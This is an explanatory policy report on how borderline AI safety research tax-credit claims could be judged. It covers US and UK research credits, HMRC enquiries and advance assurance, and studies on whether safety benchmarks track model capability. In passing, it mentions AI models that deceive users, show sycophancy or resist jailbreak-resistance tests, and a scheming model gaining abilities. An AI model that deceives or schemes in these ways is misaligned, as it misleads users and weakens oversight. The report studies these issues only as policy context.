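# Who should certify borderline AI safety research claims: tax authorities, technical agencies or AI safety institutes

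## What is a borderline AI safety research claim, and who has to judge it?

A research tax credit reduces the tax a company owes by a percentage of what it spends on qualifying research. Governments offer these credits because a company that pays for research rarely keeps all of the benefit, and so tends to do less of it than the public would want. In the United States, a campaign group and two law professors have proposed a separate credit for AI safety research, meaning work that makes AI systems less likely to deceive people, help someone build a weapon or act outside human control. Someone would have to decide which spending qualifies. This could be the tax authority, which is familiar with companies' accounts, a technical agency with scientists on its staff, or an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, such as the UK AI Security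 Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### From spending to payment

The existing US research credit, in section 41 of the tax code, shows how a company claims a credit. The company spends money on a project during the year, much of it on staff and computing, and keeps records. When it files its tax return, it makes a claim, which is a statement that certain spending earns the credit. According to Compute Law Blog's summary of the statute, the main part of the credit equals 20 percent of qualifying research spending above a base amount, and it reduces tax dollar for dollar. A company that owes $30 million and holds a $10 million credit pays $20 million. If the credit exceeds the tax owed, the company cannot use all of it that year unless the law makes the credit refundable, in which case the government pays out the difference.

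Strike Tax's *AI and the R&D Tax Credit*, a commercial guide, lists the four conditions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, applies. The work must aim at a new or improved product, process or technique, and it must rest on engineering, computer science or the natural sciences. There must also be technological uncertainty about how to achieve this aim, and the company must experiment by systematically comparing alternatives. According to Compute Law Blog, building a custom machine-learning model often passes because the team does not know in advance which design or training method will reach the accuracy it wants. The statute excludes routine data collection and research after commercial production has begun.

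Some disputes over such claims concern only money. Section 41 covers certain payments for rented computers, but Treasury regulations require that someone else own and operate the machines away from the company's premises. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* criticises this rule as a poor fit for reserved capacity in modern data centres. A lawyer with the rental contract can settle that kind of question, but deciding whether an experiment resolved a scientific uncertainty takes someone who understands the experiment.

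Governments check claims at different times and through different bodies. In an audit, which the UK calls an enquiry, the tax authority checks a claim after the company has filed it. For an advance ruling, the company describes its project before filing, and the tax authority explains how the rules apply to it. Certification is a technical body's formal finding that a project meets the scientific part of the test. Under allocation, an agency divides a capped amount of credits among the projects it selects, so a project that qualifies may still receive nothing.

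### The second test

A developer can earn the ordinary US research credit for a faster chatbot as readily as for a safer one. A safety credit would also require the research to serve safety. Plenty of work clearly meets only one of these two requirements. Paying contractors to log a chatbot's harmful answers every month helps safety, but it looks like routine data collection. A new training method that makes a model write code twice as fast may be excellent research but have no safety purpose.

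Suppose a developer spends $40 million training a model to criticise other models' answers. The critic exposes deceptive answers, which mislead the user about what a model did or what information it had. The developer also uses the criticism to make its commercial product more accurate, and the product sells better. A certifier would have to decide whether this work is safety research.

One competent reviewer could say yes, because people need a way to catch a model that misleads them. Another could call the work product development with a useful side effect. They could also disagree on the first test. The early runs are experiments, because nobody yet knows whether a critic can catch a lie, but later runs may only repeat a working method at a larger scale. A claim is borderline when, as here, informed reviewers could disagree about whether the work is research or whether it serves safety.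 Whoever decides can make a false approval, which grants the credit to work that should not get it, or a false refusal, which denies it to work that should. With a 25 percent credit, the decision determines whether this project receives $10 million.

### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

The critic project belongs to a research area called scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute over this area. Supporters hold that nobody can supervise superhuman systems without such methods. Opponents reply that developers will need superhuman feedback to train stronger models anyway, so scalable oversight is itself capability research. Ren and colleagues thought such verbal arguments could go on forever and proposed measuring instead.

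Ren and colleagues first put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests (mathematics, medical questions, common sense and so on) into a table $B$, rescaling each test to mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find $PC_1$, the direction along which the models differed most, and took model $i$'s position on that direction, $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$, as its capability score. This score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they computed the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. The correlation is 100 percent when both scores put the models in the same order, zero when the orders are unrelated and minus 100 percent when one order reverses the other. They treated anything under 40 percent as low; by comparison, the capability tests correlated with one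 another at 67.5 percent on average.

Their results for chat models, with every benchmark turned so that a higher score means safer, ran from one end of the scale to the other:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
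| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions (scalable oversight) | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study tracked general capability, so a developer could raise them by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. The study's title refers to this practice. The result is awkward for the critic project because both scalable oversight datasets behaved like ordinary capability tests.

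The choice of metric mattered as much as the choice of topic. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On the same language test, calibration's correlation with accuracy was 20.1 percent using root mean squared calibration error and 95.5 percent using the Brier score. The Brier score adds to the calibration error a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so across models it mostly reflects accuracy. A claimant that can choose its own metric could therefore strongly influence the verdict.

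A tax reviewer could learn only so much from this correlation, because it describes a benchmark across many models, whereas a claim concerns one project. Even if truthfulness scores generally rise with model size, a technique may well make a given model more truthful without making it larger or more capable. A reviewer could check this by comparing the same model before and after the technique is applied. Ren and colleagues were sceptical of relying on such comparisons, since researchers had drifted away from similar norms before. But a tax authority, unlike a research community, can refuse to pay without the comparison. Ren and colleagues also observed that researchers have reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. Companies would have the same reason to do so when claiming a tax credit.

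Later studies suggest the overlap is less uniform. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates lying from being wrong. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest, and fairly simple interventions improved honesty. So the critic's developer could in principle show that deception fell by more than the gain in accuracy explains. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents (models that act through software tools), similarly reports that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains alone would predict.

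The measurements are unreliable, though. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the four, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, which is close to the critic's job. Scores on it correlated at +0.71 with a general knowledge test when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but at only +0.16 when they scored models just on the share of harmless records correctly cleared. That second correlation had been +0.85 when they had tested nine models. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.690 on R-Judge's headline score, above five of the 21 models with valid results, so a reviewer who relied on that score could approve a critic that flags everything. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and describe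 their analyses as exploratory, so their correlations are rough too, but the flaw in the headline score follows directly from how it is calculated.

No benchmark can settle what safety means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-2 in knowledge and coherence, yet which a reviewer may judge worse because it can help with weapon design. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a disagreement within the safety field. Making a model hallucinate less helps people who want trustworthy answers, but it may also strengthen abilities that a scheming model would need, which would trouble a reviewer whose main fear is loss of control. The paper leaves this as an open research question, and a tax reviewer assessing the critic project would have to decide without an answer.

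### Two proposals, and the judge in each

In March 2025, Axios reported, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans to put a tax credit for AI safety into that year's budget package. Its two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a 25 percent credit for work in eight areas: governance, security, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions where security requires them) and maintain a public policy on how it assesses and handles risk. The credit would expire after ten years.

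The Treasury and the IRS would run it. They "may consult" the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, along with the Federal Trade Commission and others, when setting definitions and eligibility requirements. But the memo gives NIST no say on individual claims, so an IRS examiner would judge the critic project.

The eight areas would give that examiner little help because they are topics. The critic project fits easily under alignment, which the memo describes as "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values". Silva (2026) draws the boundary differently. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva sorted 69,290 conference papers into exclusive classes and called the definitions the study's main design decision. Silva put discrimination and privacy under ethics, and the robustness of narrow systems under reliability, so a good part of what Americans for Responsible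 Innovation would subsidise is not safety research by these definitions. The memo also has no rule for a cost with two purposes, so the developer of the critic could claim all $40 million, half of it or nothing, and defend each figure.

The group's explanation leaves it unclear how much money is at stake. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending. A 25 percent credit would be worth $10 million, cutting Matrix's federal tax, at the 21 percent rate, from $210 million to $200 million. But Haykel calls the $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. Exempting $10 million of income would cut the tax only to $207.9 million, a saving of $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the qualifying spending. Both the memo and the article call the measure a 25 percent credit, so a $10 million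 saving is the more natural reading, but legislation would have to specify this.

Haykel applies the 25 percent to all of Matrix's qualifying spending once it exceeds last year's total, whereas the section 41 credit rewards only spending above its base. Under Haykel's calculation, the ruling on a borderline project can therefore decide whether a developer gets any credit for its undisputed research. Suppose a developer spent $50 million on undisputed safety research last year and spends $45 million this year, plus $40 million on the critic project. If the IRS accepts the critic project, qualifying spending is $85 million and the credit is $21.25 million. If the IRS rejects it, qualifying spending is below last year's level and the developer gets nothing.

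The second proposal comes from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama, in *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026). They argue that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, and that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They propose a tax credit for safety research, modeled partly on the US credit for research into rare-disease drugs, along with incentives for buyers of secure AI products and a mechanism that reclaims tax benefits from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work.

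Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, concedes that the most serious objection is the difficulty of telling safety investment from general capability work. He answers that he and Eyal-Cohen have designed "attestation and audit mechanisms" to address it. In an attestation, someone formally vouches for the facts in a claim; an audit tests whether those facts are true. Arbel does not specify in the essay who would attest to a research claim, or against what standard. The only attestation body he mentions there has a different task, keeping a public leaderboard of safety achievements.

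The 2025 draft of Arbel's article, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, covered administration in more detail. According to a review by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, the draft ties the credit to broad but verifiable categories of spending, such as alignment research, robustness testing, interpretability and workforce training, to be refined as the field matures. Workforce training is easy to verify, but it would struggle to pass the research test. Narotzki also reports that the draft acknowledges tax authorities may lack the expertise to evaluate AI claims and could need extensive retraining or outside experts. According to a machine-generated summary of the draft on Arbel's website, the IRS would draw on its experience with ordinary research claims, demand detailed safety documentation and use emerging industry benchmarks. If that summary is accurate, the tax authority would remain the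 judge, and some of its evidence would come from the kind of test that Ren and colleagues found to track capability.

Arbel doubts that companies would bother to cheat. He argues that they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputation. He may be right about elaborate schemes, but the critic project doesn't require one. Its developer may have planned the work for commercial reasons, and could then claim the credit with only some paperwork and a plausible, perhaps even sincere, description.

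No government is known to have enacted a tax credit for AI safety research by October 2026. In the US, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored the immediate deduction of research costs in general (Bloomberg Law, *Fixing the R&D Tax Code Blunder Isn't a Victory, It's a Reset*, 2025). In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether the US or the UK would, before 2029, give tax incentives to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. That is a narrower idea than a safety research credit, and the Initiative noted that no such legislation had gone beyond the proposal stage. Arbel was still arguing for a safety credit in April 2026. Safety work that counts as research can already earn the ordinary section 41 credit, which does not require the IRS to judge whether the work improves safety.

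## What happens when the tax authority checks a claim only after it is filed?

The UK and the US both let a company work out its own research credit, and most claimants receive the money without anyone questioning the science. The tax authority examines a minority of claims, some before it pays and some after. If Congress adopted the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the critic project would go through this process at the IRS. The British version is easier to assess because HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has measured how often research claims are wrong, and companies have publicly disputed whether its officers understand the research they judge.

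### A UK enquiry, step by step

A company claiming for the first time, or after a long gap, must now notify HMRC within six months of the end of its accounting period (HMRC, 2023). Since August 2023, every claimant has also had to submit an additional information form. The company uses it to break down its costs, name an officer responsible for the claim and identify any agent who helped prepare it. For each project it describes, the company explains what people in the field already knew, what advance it sought, which uncertainties stood in the way and how it tried to resolve them. A company with up to three projects must describe them all, while a company with more than three must generally describe enough to cover at least half of its spending.

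In the UK test, an uncertainty counts only if a competent professional, someone with knowledge and experience of the field, could not easily resolve it. The developer of the critic would have to explain why a good machine-learning engineer could not have predicted whether it would catch deceptive answers. The form has no question about who the company's own competent professionals are. HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026) record that, at a March 2026 meeting with companies and advisers, someone suggested adding one and HMRC agreed to consider it.

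HMRC assesses the risk of every claim but can examine only a limited number in detail. About 2,000 of the largest businesses have their own HMRC compliance manager, who follows their tax affairs from year to year. According to *R&D tax enquiries*, a guide by the accountancy firm BDO, HMRC checks 20 percent of claims before payment. Dunkleys, another accountancy firm, gives the same share for 2024, up from 5 percent two years earlier, and says about 500 officers do this work. Neither firm's figures are official. The officers also have limited time, because HMRC aims to process 85 percent of payable claims within 40 days. In 2025–26 it processed 89 percent within that time, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

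HMRC normally has about a year after a company files on time to open an enquiry. Companies contest the deadline. In the Upper Tribunal's *Assembly Global Networks Ltd v The Commissioners* (2025), the dispute was whether a letter dated 15 July 2022 had reached the company's registered office by 31 July. After the first year, HMRC can reopen a return only on narrower grounds. It can go back up to four years in general, six if the company was careless and 20 if it acted deliberately.

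During the enquiry, an officer sends questions, and the company answers with records and explanations from its engineers. If the officer refuses the claim, the company can ask a different HMRC officer to review the decision, try mediation, or appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where most tax disputes begin. The company must prove that its work more likely than not met the test. Either side can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law.

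Losing the claim does not automatically bring a penalty. HMRC can charge up to 30 percent of the tax at stake for a careless error, up to 70 percent for a deliberate one, and up to 100 percent for one that the company also concealed. In *The Commissioners for HMRC v Sintra Global, Inc & Anor* (2025), a VAT case, the Court of Appeal held that HMRC must prove the facts that justify a penalty but does not have to prove the underlying tax, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A company could therefore lose its credit because it failed to prove its research and still escape a penalty because HMRC failed to prove carelessness, which is a likely result for an honest borderline claim.

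### An examination in the US

An American company claims the research tax credit on Form 6765. The IRS has added a Section G, where the company describes its "business components", meaning the products, processes or software it wanted to improve. It lists them from the most expensive down until it has covered 80 percent of its qualifying spending or reached 50 components. For each, it states what information it sought to discover and divides the cost among wages, supplies, rented computers and outside contractors. Some smaller claimants are exempt. The IRS made the section optional at first and scheduled it to become compulsory for tax years beginning after 2025, so most companies would first have to complete it in 2027.

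This is less technical detail than HMRC collects. The critic could be listed on the form as a single component with a short description. The IRS would learn which training runs were experiments only if it opened an examination and asked.

A revenue agent, usually someone with an accounting background, leads the examination. When the case depends on a technical question the agent cannot settle, the agent can bring in an IRS staff engineer. The IRS can also hire outside experts, who may testify if the case goes to trial. In 2019 Congress limited these contractors' role in examinations. To give an expert evaluation, they may read records the IRS has summoned, but only IRS staff and lawyers may question a witness under oath.

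As in the UK, the company generally bears the burden of proof, and it can lose a claim for real engineering work if its records are poor. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a federal appeals court refused the credit to the owner of a shipyard that had built new kinds of vessel. The law requires at least 80 percent of the research activity to be part of a process of experimentation, and the court had no sound way to calculate that share from the company's records. The critic's developer could have the same problem if it did not record where the experiments ended.

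The IRS normally has three years after filing to demand more tax. But a company may carry an unused credit forward for up to 20 years (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, 2026), and the IRS can recheck the credit when the company finally uses it. By then the engineers who did the research may have left. The usual penalty is 20 percent of the underpaid tax, unless the company had reasonable cause for its position. A company that disagrees can go to the IRS's appeals office and then to the Tax Court, where it can contest the bill before paying. Or it can pay first and sue for a refund in another federal court.

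### What random checks found

Ordinary enquiries are a poor guide to how many claims are wrong, because officers choose claims that already look suspicious. HMRC therefore randomly selected 500 claims made by small and medium-sized companies in 2020–21 for full audits. It had previously estimated that 3.6 percent of research relief for that year was lost to error and fraud. With 97 percent of the audits finished, it scaled up the results, added a separate estimate for large companies and raised the figure to 16.7 percent.

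About half of the claims contained an error. HMRC reported signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of the claims. In a further 25 percent, officers disallowed the whole claim because they found no qualifying research, but they saw no sign that the company had meant to deceive anyone. In 19 percent, they found real research but an inflated claim. In the officers' judgment, disagreement or confusion about what counts as research was therefore more common than fraud.

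The estimates have fallen since. The 2021–22 figure below comes from Kingsley Napley's *Get Onbord Limited* (2024), which cites HMRC's report. The 2022–23 figure comes from the National Audit Office's *HMRC accounts 2024-25*, and the rest come from HMRC's own publications.

| Year | Estimated error and fraud | Share of research relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £1.13 billion | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | £1.34 billion | 17.6% |
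| 2022–23 | £759 million | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | £493 million | 6.4% |
| 2025–26 (illustrative) | £475 million | 5.3% |

The last row is a projection, and even the 2023–24 estimate has a range of 3.8 to 11.1 percent. HMRC attributes the projected improvement to the additional information form and to the schemes that replaced the old ones in 2024. Errors in research relief and Child Benefit were still large enough that the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government departments, qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts.

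AI developers that could spend $40 million on one project do not resemble the typical company in the sample. In 2020–21, an estimated 78 percent of the value of claims on less than £10,000 of spending was wrong, compared with 13 percent for claims on more than £1 million. For large businesses, HMRC now gives an illustrative error rate of 1.3 percent. Until this year it derived the large-company figure from assumptions. It has since had experienced caseworkers do desk reviews of random samples of those claims. This is better evidence, but a desk review may well miss a weak project with a persuasive description.

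All of these figures also depend on officers judging claims correctly. If an officer rejects a sampled claim that a competent scientist would have accepted, HMRC's estimate of error goes up even though the mistake was HMRC's. The estimates cover overpayments, but there is no matching figure for relief that officers wrongly refused. This could matter a great deal for borderline research, though it hardly matters for a small bakery's claim.

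### Officers who are not scientists

Companies have long complained that HMRC's officers do not understand the work they reject. The UK government's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025) summarises 110 written responses, in which this complaint came up repeatedly. Greene, in *What does it take to prove an R&D tax relief claim*, adds that HMRC too often says it has consulted "internal specialists", such as IT experts, and is still not satisfied. Neither source is neutral, because Greene is a tax litigator who represents companies and many of the consultation responses came from firms that are paid to prepare claims. In one case, however, the complaint went before a tribunal.

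Get Onbord Ltd developed software for "know your client" checks, which banks and other businesses use to confirm a customer's identity and assess the customer's risk. The company's advisers described the aim as a novel, automated AI process for verification and risk profiling, according to *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024) by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. The software incorporated open-source components, code and databases, according to ACCA's *A new dawn for R&D in software development*, so the dispute was about the combination of these parts. The company maintained that its software was more than a routine adaptation of what already existed. HMRC replied that the project had not advanced overall knowledge or capability in the field, which the UK definition of research requires.

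The company sent HMRC more information. The officer called the work "impressive" but refused the claim again, as Taxation's *Application satisfied tests for research and development* (2024) recounts. The company then gave the tribunal considerable evidence about what it had built. This evidence impressed the tribunal, which noted that the officer had no technology experience.

*R&D tax dispute stresses the importance of providing the right evidence*, an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, sets out the tribunal's reasoning. The judges took a new function that solves a real problem in a new and creative way as "at least an indication" of an appreciable technological advance. Since the company had brought evidence that its software went beyond routine adaptation, the evidential burden shifted to HMRC, which had to produce evidence to the contrary but had offered only assertion. The overall burden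 of proof stayed with the company, and the tribunal said it was creating no new principle of law. It asked only whether the company's case was more likely right than wrong on the evidence, and in July 2024 it decided in favour of the company, which was by then in liquidation.

HMRC lost because it answered technical evidence with none of its own. It could have hired an expert, so the ruling does not require tax officers to have science degrees. A company with weaker evidence might have lost even without expert evidence from HMRC. Haslehurst, in *Get Onbord Ltd*, warns other claimants that the decision does not bind later tribunals. In May 2026, the First-tier Tribunal applied the same research guidelines in *Beer Express Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) and dismissed the company's appeal.

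For AI claims, the more worrying part of Get Onbord may be how little the company needed to shift the burden. Almost any useful AI product performs a new function and solves somebody's problem, as the critic certainly would. If a tax authority has nobody who can explain why a project was routine, a well-documented borderline claim will tend to win on appeal, whether or not it deserves to. A new function is also no evidence that the research served safety, so the reasoning in Get Onbord would not help a tribunal apply the second test of a safety credit.

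HMRC answers the complaint by saying that its officers were never meant to be scientists. Its manual used to state that caseworkers would not present themselves as competent professionals in any field of science or technology. HMRC removed that sentence in May 2025. When asked why at the March 2026 meeting, it replied that its approach had not changed, and that caseworkers test the evidence against the guidelines and the law and are "not held out to be competent professionals".

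This is a reasonable defence in many cases. An officer needs no machine-learning experience to notice that a company has described a website redesign as research, or that its records contradict its form. Judges also decide technical disputes without being engineers, but they usually hear experts from both sides, whereas an officer in an enquiry may hear only from the claimant's. When experts would disagree about a project, the officer needs to hear from one besides the claimant's.

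HMRC has few technical specialists available. It promises in its manual that its own digital and IT staff will support caseworkers in software enquiries, but one participant at the meeting put the wait at three to four months. HMRC acknowledged that this team's capacity was limited and said it was reviewing the arrangement. It also said that letting companies escalate complex science to a sector specialist would not be a proportionate use of its resources. It has set up a panel of six outside experts in fields including AI, life sciences and advanced manufacturing, which held its first full meeting in January 2026. The panel advises on guidance but cannot see taxpayers' records and takes no part in enquiries, so the AI experts HMRC has recruited would not review the critic's file.

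By 2023 HMRC had more than doubled its compliance staff for research claims in three years, an increase that included 300 extra people, and had created a unit to deal with abuse. In 2026 it is moving work away from the team that ran large campaigns aimed at small businesses, which has stopped opening new research cases. HMRC plans to expand its Incentives and Reliefs team, which will open more detailed enquiries into complex risks. GrantTree, a firm of claim advisers, expects bigger companies to receive more of the attention (*HMRC Shifts R&D Enquiry Focus to Larger Claims*). The change should put more experienced officers on claims like the critic, though their speciality is tax relief. HMRC is also testing an AI tool that summarises research reports for caseworkers, so far only on closed cases.

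### The case for waiting

Checking claims only after filing takes little staff time for the number of claims it covers. The UK received 89,300 research claims for 2020–21. If a technical reviewer had spent one day on each, the work would have taken about 400 people a full year, much of it spent on claims that nobody disputed. A safety credit would have far fewer claimants, because few companies do this research on any scale, so light checking would save much less work than it does for the general credit.

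The better argument is that an examiner who arrives after the work is done can read the experiment logs, code and results. In the critic's case, the examiner could see whether the developer compared the model's deceptive answers before and after training, or stopped measuring them once the commercial product had improved. An official who approves a project in advance has only the company's plan. HMRC offers some companies an answer before they file, but that answer cannot cover work they later do differently.

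Because the field moves quickly, a method that was uncertain when the team tried it may be standard practice by the time an officer asks about it, and the original doubt can then look exaggerated. Asked at the March 2026 meeting how it prevented officers from relying on outdated baselines, HMRC said that questions should be relevant to the claim and that companies should raise any problem with the caseworker first. A company's best protection is probably its own dated records. Taxation's discussion of Get Onbord distinguishes evidence from "after-the-event explanations".

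The larger difficulty is that most borderline claims would never reach an examiner. Suppose the critic's developer thinks its $10 million claim has an even chance of surviving a check, and the authority checks one claim in five. Suppose too that every rejection brings a 30 percent penalty, the UK maximum for carelessness. There is then an 80 percent chance that nobody looks, a 10 percent chance that an officer approves the claim and a 10 percent chance that the company loses the credit and pays $3 million. Leaving aside interest and advisers' fees, the claim is worth $8.7 million on average:

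$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 3 = 8.7$$

If examination were certain, the same claim would be worth $3.5 million. A careful company would probably avoid the penalty, which makes filing even more attractive. So under ordinary audit, claimants effectively decide most borderline cases themselves. A government could keep the advantages of seeing finished work and still examine every large safety claim, because there would be so few. It would need technical reviewers, as Canada already has for research claims after filing.

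## What does the UK tax authority offer before a claim is filed?

HMRC will tell some smaller companies, before they file a claim, whether it accepts their work as research. This is called advance assurance, the British version of an advance ruling. One service covers a small company's entire first claim. Under the other, a pilot that began in May 2026, HMRC answers up to two specific questions. Large companies cannot use either service.

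### Assurance for a first claim

The older service dates from 2015, and HMRC first published its guide, *Check if you can apply for advance assurance*, on 30 November that year. To apply now, a company must have fewer than 50 employees and a turnover below £2 million. The company and any linked companies in its group must not have claimed research relief before, according to HMRC's *Apply for full claim advance assurance*.

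The company prepares its accounts and past tax returns and names someone who knows the research first-hand, such as a director or research manager. HMRC phones the company, which has to explain what was uncertain, how the team tried to resolve it and what the work cost. The call is usually short, but a complex project can lead to a longer discussion or a visit.

If HMRC agrees, its approval covers the company's claims for its first three accounting periods, normally three years. During that time the company can expect HMRC not to open an enquiry, as long as it does the work it described. HMRC may contact the company after the first claim to check this. The approval lapses after the third period, and the company cannot renew it because it will already have claimed.

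*R&D tax relief advance clearances* (2025), an HMRC consultation document, reported only about 80 applications in 2023–24 from roughly 11,500 eligible companies. That is a take-up rate of 0.7 percent, and it was falling.

Most people who answered the consultation had heard of the service, but few had used it. According to the UK government's summary, they complained of narrow eligibility rules, long waits, unclear guidance and inconsistent decisions with vague feedback. Some agents said their clients thought applying would invite scrutiny. The accountants' body ICAEW said in its response, *R&D tax relief advance clearance consultation* (2025), that many of its members thought claimants might prefer to deal with HMRC's questions only if an enquiry came.

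This is a sensible calculation for a borderline claim, because applying replaces a small chance of a check with a certain one. For example, a £100,000 claim might have the odds used earlier for the critic project, with a one in five chance of a check, an even chance of surviving it and a 30 percent penalty for failing. Filing without asking is then worth £87,000 on average, while asking first, and dropping the claim if HMRC refuses, is worth £50,000. HMRC says it checked 17 percent of claims in 2023–24, which makes asking look slightly worse still. Most companies evidently don't ask, though one that needs the money for next year's salaries may accept the lower average to get an early answer.

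### Compulsory clearance, fees and specialists

The 2025 consultation set out three possible services. Under option A, growing companies could talk informally with HMRC before or soon after research began. Option B would have required companies in certain sectors to get binding assurance on their whole claim shortly before filing. Under option C, a company could ask HMRC to check its claim before paying it rather than afterwards, so the company would never have to hand money back.

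HMRC leaned towards making advance assurance compulsory in areas where wrong claims were very common. It argued that companies making speculative claims would avoid a voluntary service. Such a service could also hinder its work on error and fraud, because officers would be busy reassuring companies that already followed the rules. But HMRC said that "Full advance assurance for all is not feasible", given its limited staff and expertise. To free up staff, it suggested setting a minimum level of spending for relief, like the £25,000 threshold the scheme had when it began in 2000.

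Respondents liked the timing of option B, since by then a company knows what its project has become, but many wanted the service to be voluntary. Larger businesses and those with complex projects also saw value in talking to HMRC before work began. Respondents strongly opposed fees because these would disadvantage small companies, although a minority thought optional paid rulings might suit complex or high-value claims if the answers came faster or were binding. The developer of the critic would probably agree with that minority, since with $10 million of credit at stake it could afford a substantial fee and would want a firm answer.

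Respondents also asked for caseworkers with knowledge of particular sectors and for outside experts. The government pointed to HMRC's expert panel, which does not look at individual claims. HMRC's consultation listed 17 countries that require approval by a science ministry or similar agency, and it described Australia's system. Companies there register their research every year with AusIndustry, a government agency. They can also ask a separate body, Industry Innovation and Science Australia, for an advance finding on whether work is eligible, covering the current year and the next two. None of HMRC's three options gave the scientific decision to such a body.

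In November 2025 the government chose a limited pilot. It wanted to learn how many companies would apply, which questions they most wanted answered and how much staff time answering would take. HMRC had warned that every option could take staff away from compliance work, so a small trial carried less risk than a compulsory scheme.

### What the pilot answers

HMRC's advance assurance pilot opened on 18 May 2026 and runs until May 2027. Business Wales' *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief targeted advance assurance pilot* describes it as free. A company may apply if it has fewer than 500 employees and either a turnover below €100 million or assets below €86 million, according to KPMG's *UK: Voluntary pilot R&D advance assurance scheme for SMEs* (2026). Companies that have claimed before may also apply. HMRC excludes companies with an open enquiry into their tax return and those with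 a record of serious default or certain avoidance schemes.

HMRC's *Apply for targeted advance assurance on up to 2 areas* lists four questions applicants can choose from: whether a project meets the definition of research, whether overseas spending qualifies, whether they can claim for work that one company contracts to another, and whether they are exempt from a cap linked to payroll taxes. Only the first question needs scientific judgment. A company can make two applications, for the same project or different ones, with one question in each.

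The company fills in an online form with an overview of the project, its start date and expected length, a forecast of the costs, the type of records the company keeps and the name of its competent professional. According to the accountancy firm Azets, in *HMRC launches targeted advance assurance pilot for R&D claims*, applicants must also describe the advance they seek and the uncertainty that stands in its way. The form does not accept attachments, so an AI company could not include a research plan or early test results. HMRC aims to answer within 40 calendar days and may ask questions in the meantime.

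HMRC's guidance for applicants does not specify which staff decide whether a project is research. For research claims in general, trained officers do this work with support from "R&D Specialists", who specialise in the relief, according to *CIRD80520*, a page of HMRC's internal manual. HMRC also gives "due weight" to the opinion of the company's own expert, though it may enquire further.

An officer with doubts about an AI project could ask HMRC's digital and IT staff for help. But officers running enquiries reportedly wait three to four months for that help, more than twice the pilot's 40-day target. If pilot applications join the same queue, the officer would have to miss the target or decide with no scientist involved except the one the applicant chose.

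### How far the answer binds HMRC

HMRC used to describe its older service in stronger terms than it does now. In 2023, *Advance assurance for Research and Development (R&D) tax relief* promised "a guarantee" that HMRC would accept claims in line with what it had agreed with the company. HMRC removed that word from its public guide on 18 May 2026, the day the pilot opened, and now offers to "provide assurance". Its manual still uses "guarantee" for first-time claimants, so its publications are inconsistent about how much it promises.

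Under the pilot, a successful applicant receives a letter granting assurance "based on the information provided" and explaining what happens if the research changes. ICAEW's *New targeted advance assurance service for R&D launched* (2026) says the letter confirms how HMRC believes the rules apply, and notes that the service has no basis in statute. A company that described its work fully and then did that work can reasonably expect HMRC to stand by the letter. But the letter settles only the question asked, and BDO's *R&D tax relief advance clearances* calls this "limited pre-claim comfort on specific issues". The company must still submit the additional information form with its return, and HMRC can still challenge its costs.

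A refused applicant gets a letter with reasons. It cannot appeal or apply again under either service, but it can still put the claim in its tax return. HMRC "strongly" advises it to check the conditions first, and BDO reports that HMRC has warned of a significant risk of an enquiry. If HMRC then rejects the claim, the company can go to the tribunal. A company that thinks the officer misunderstood its science can therefore reach a judge only by going through the enquiry it was trying to avoid. Get Onbord won its case, but only after filing its claim and defending it. A small company with little money for lawyers may well give up after the first letter, and the tribunal's records would never show that the refusal was a mistake.

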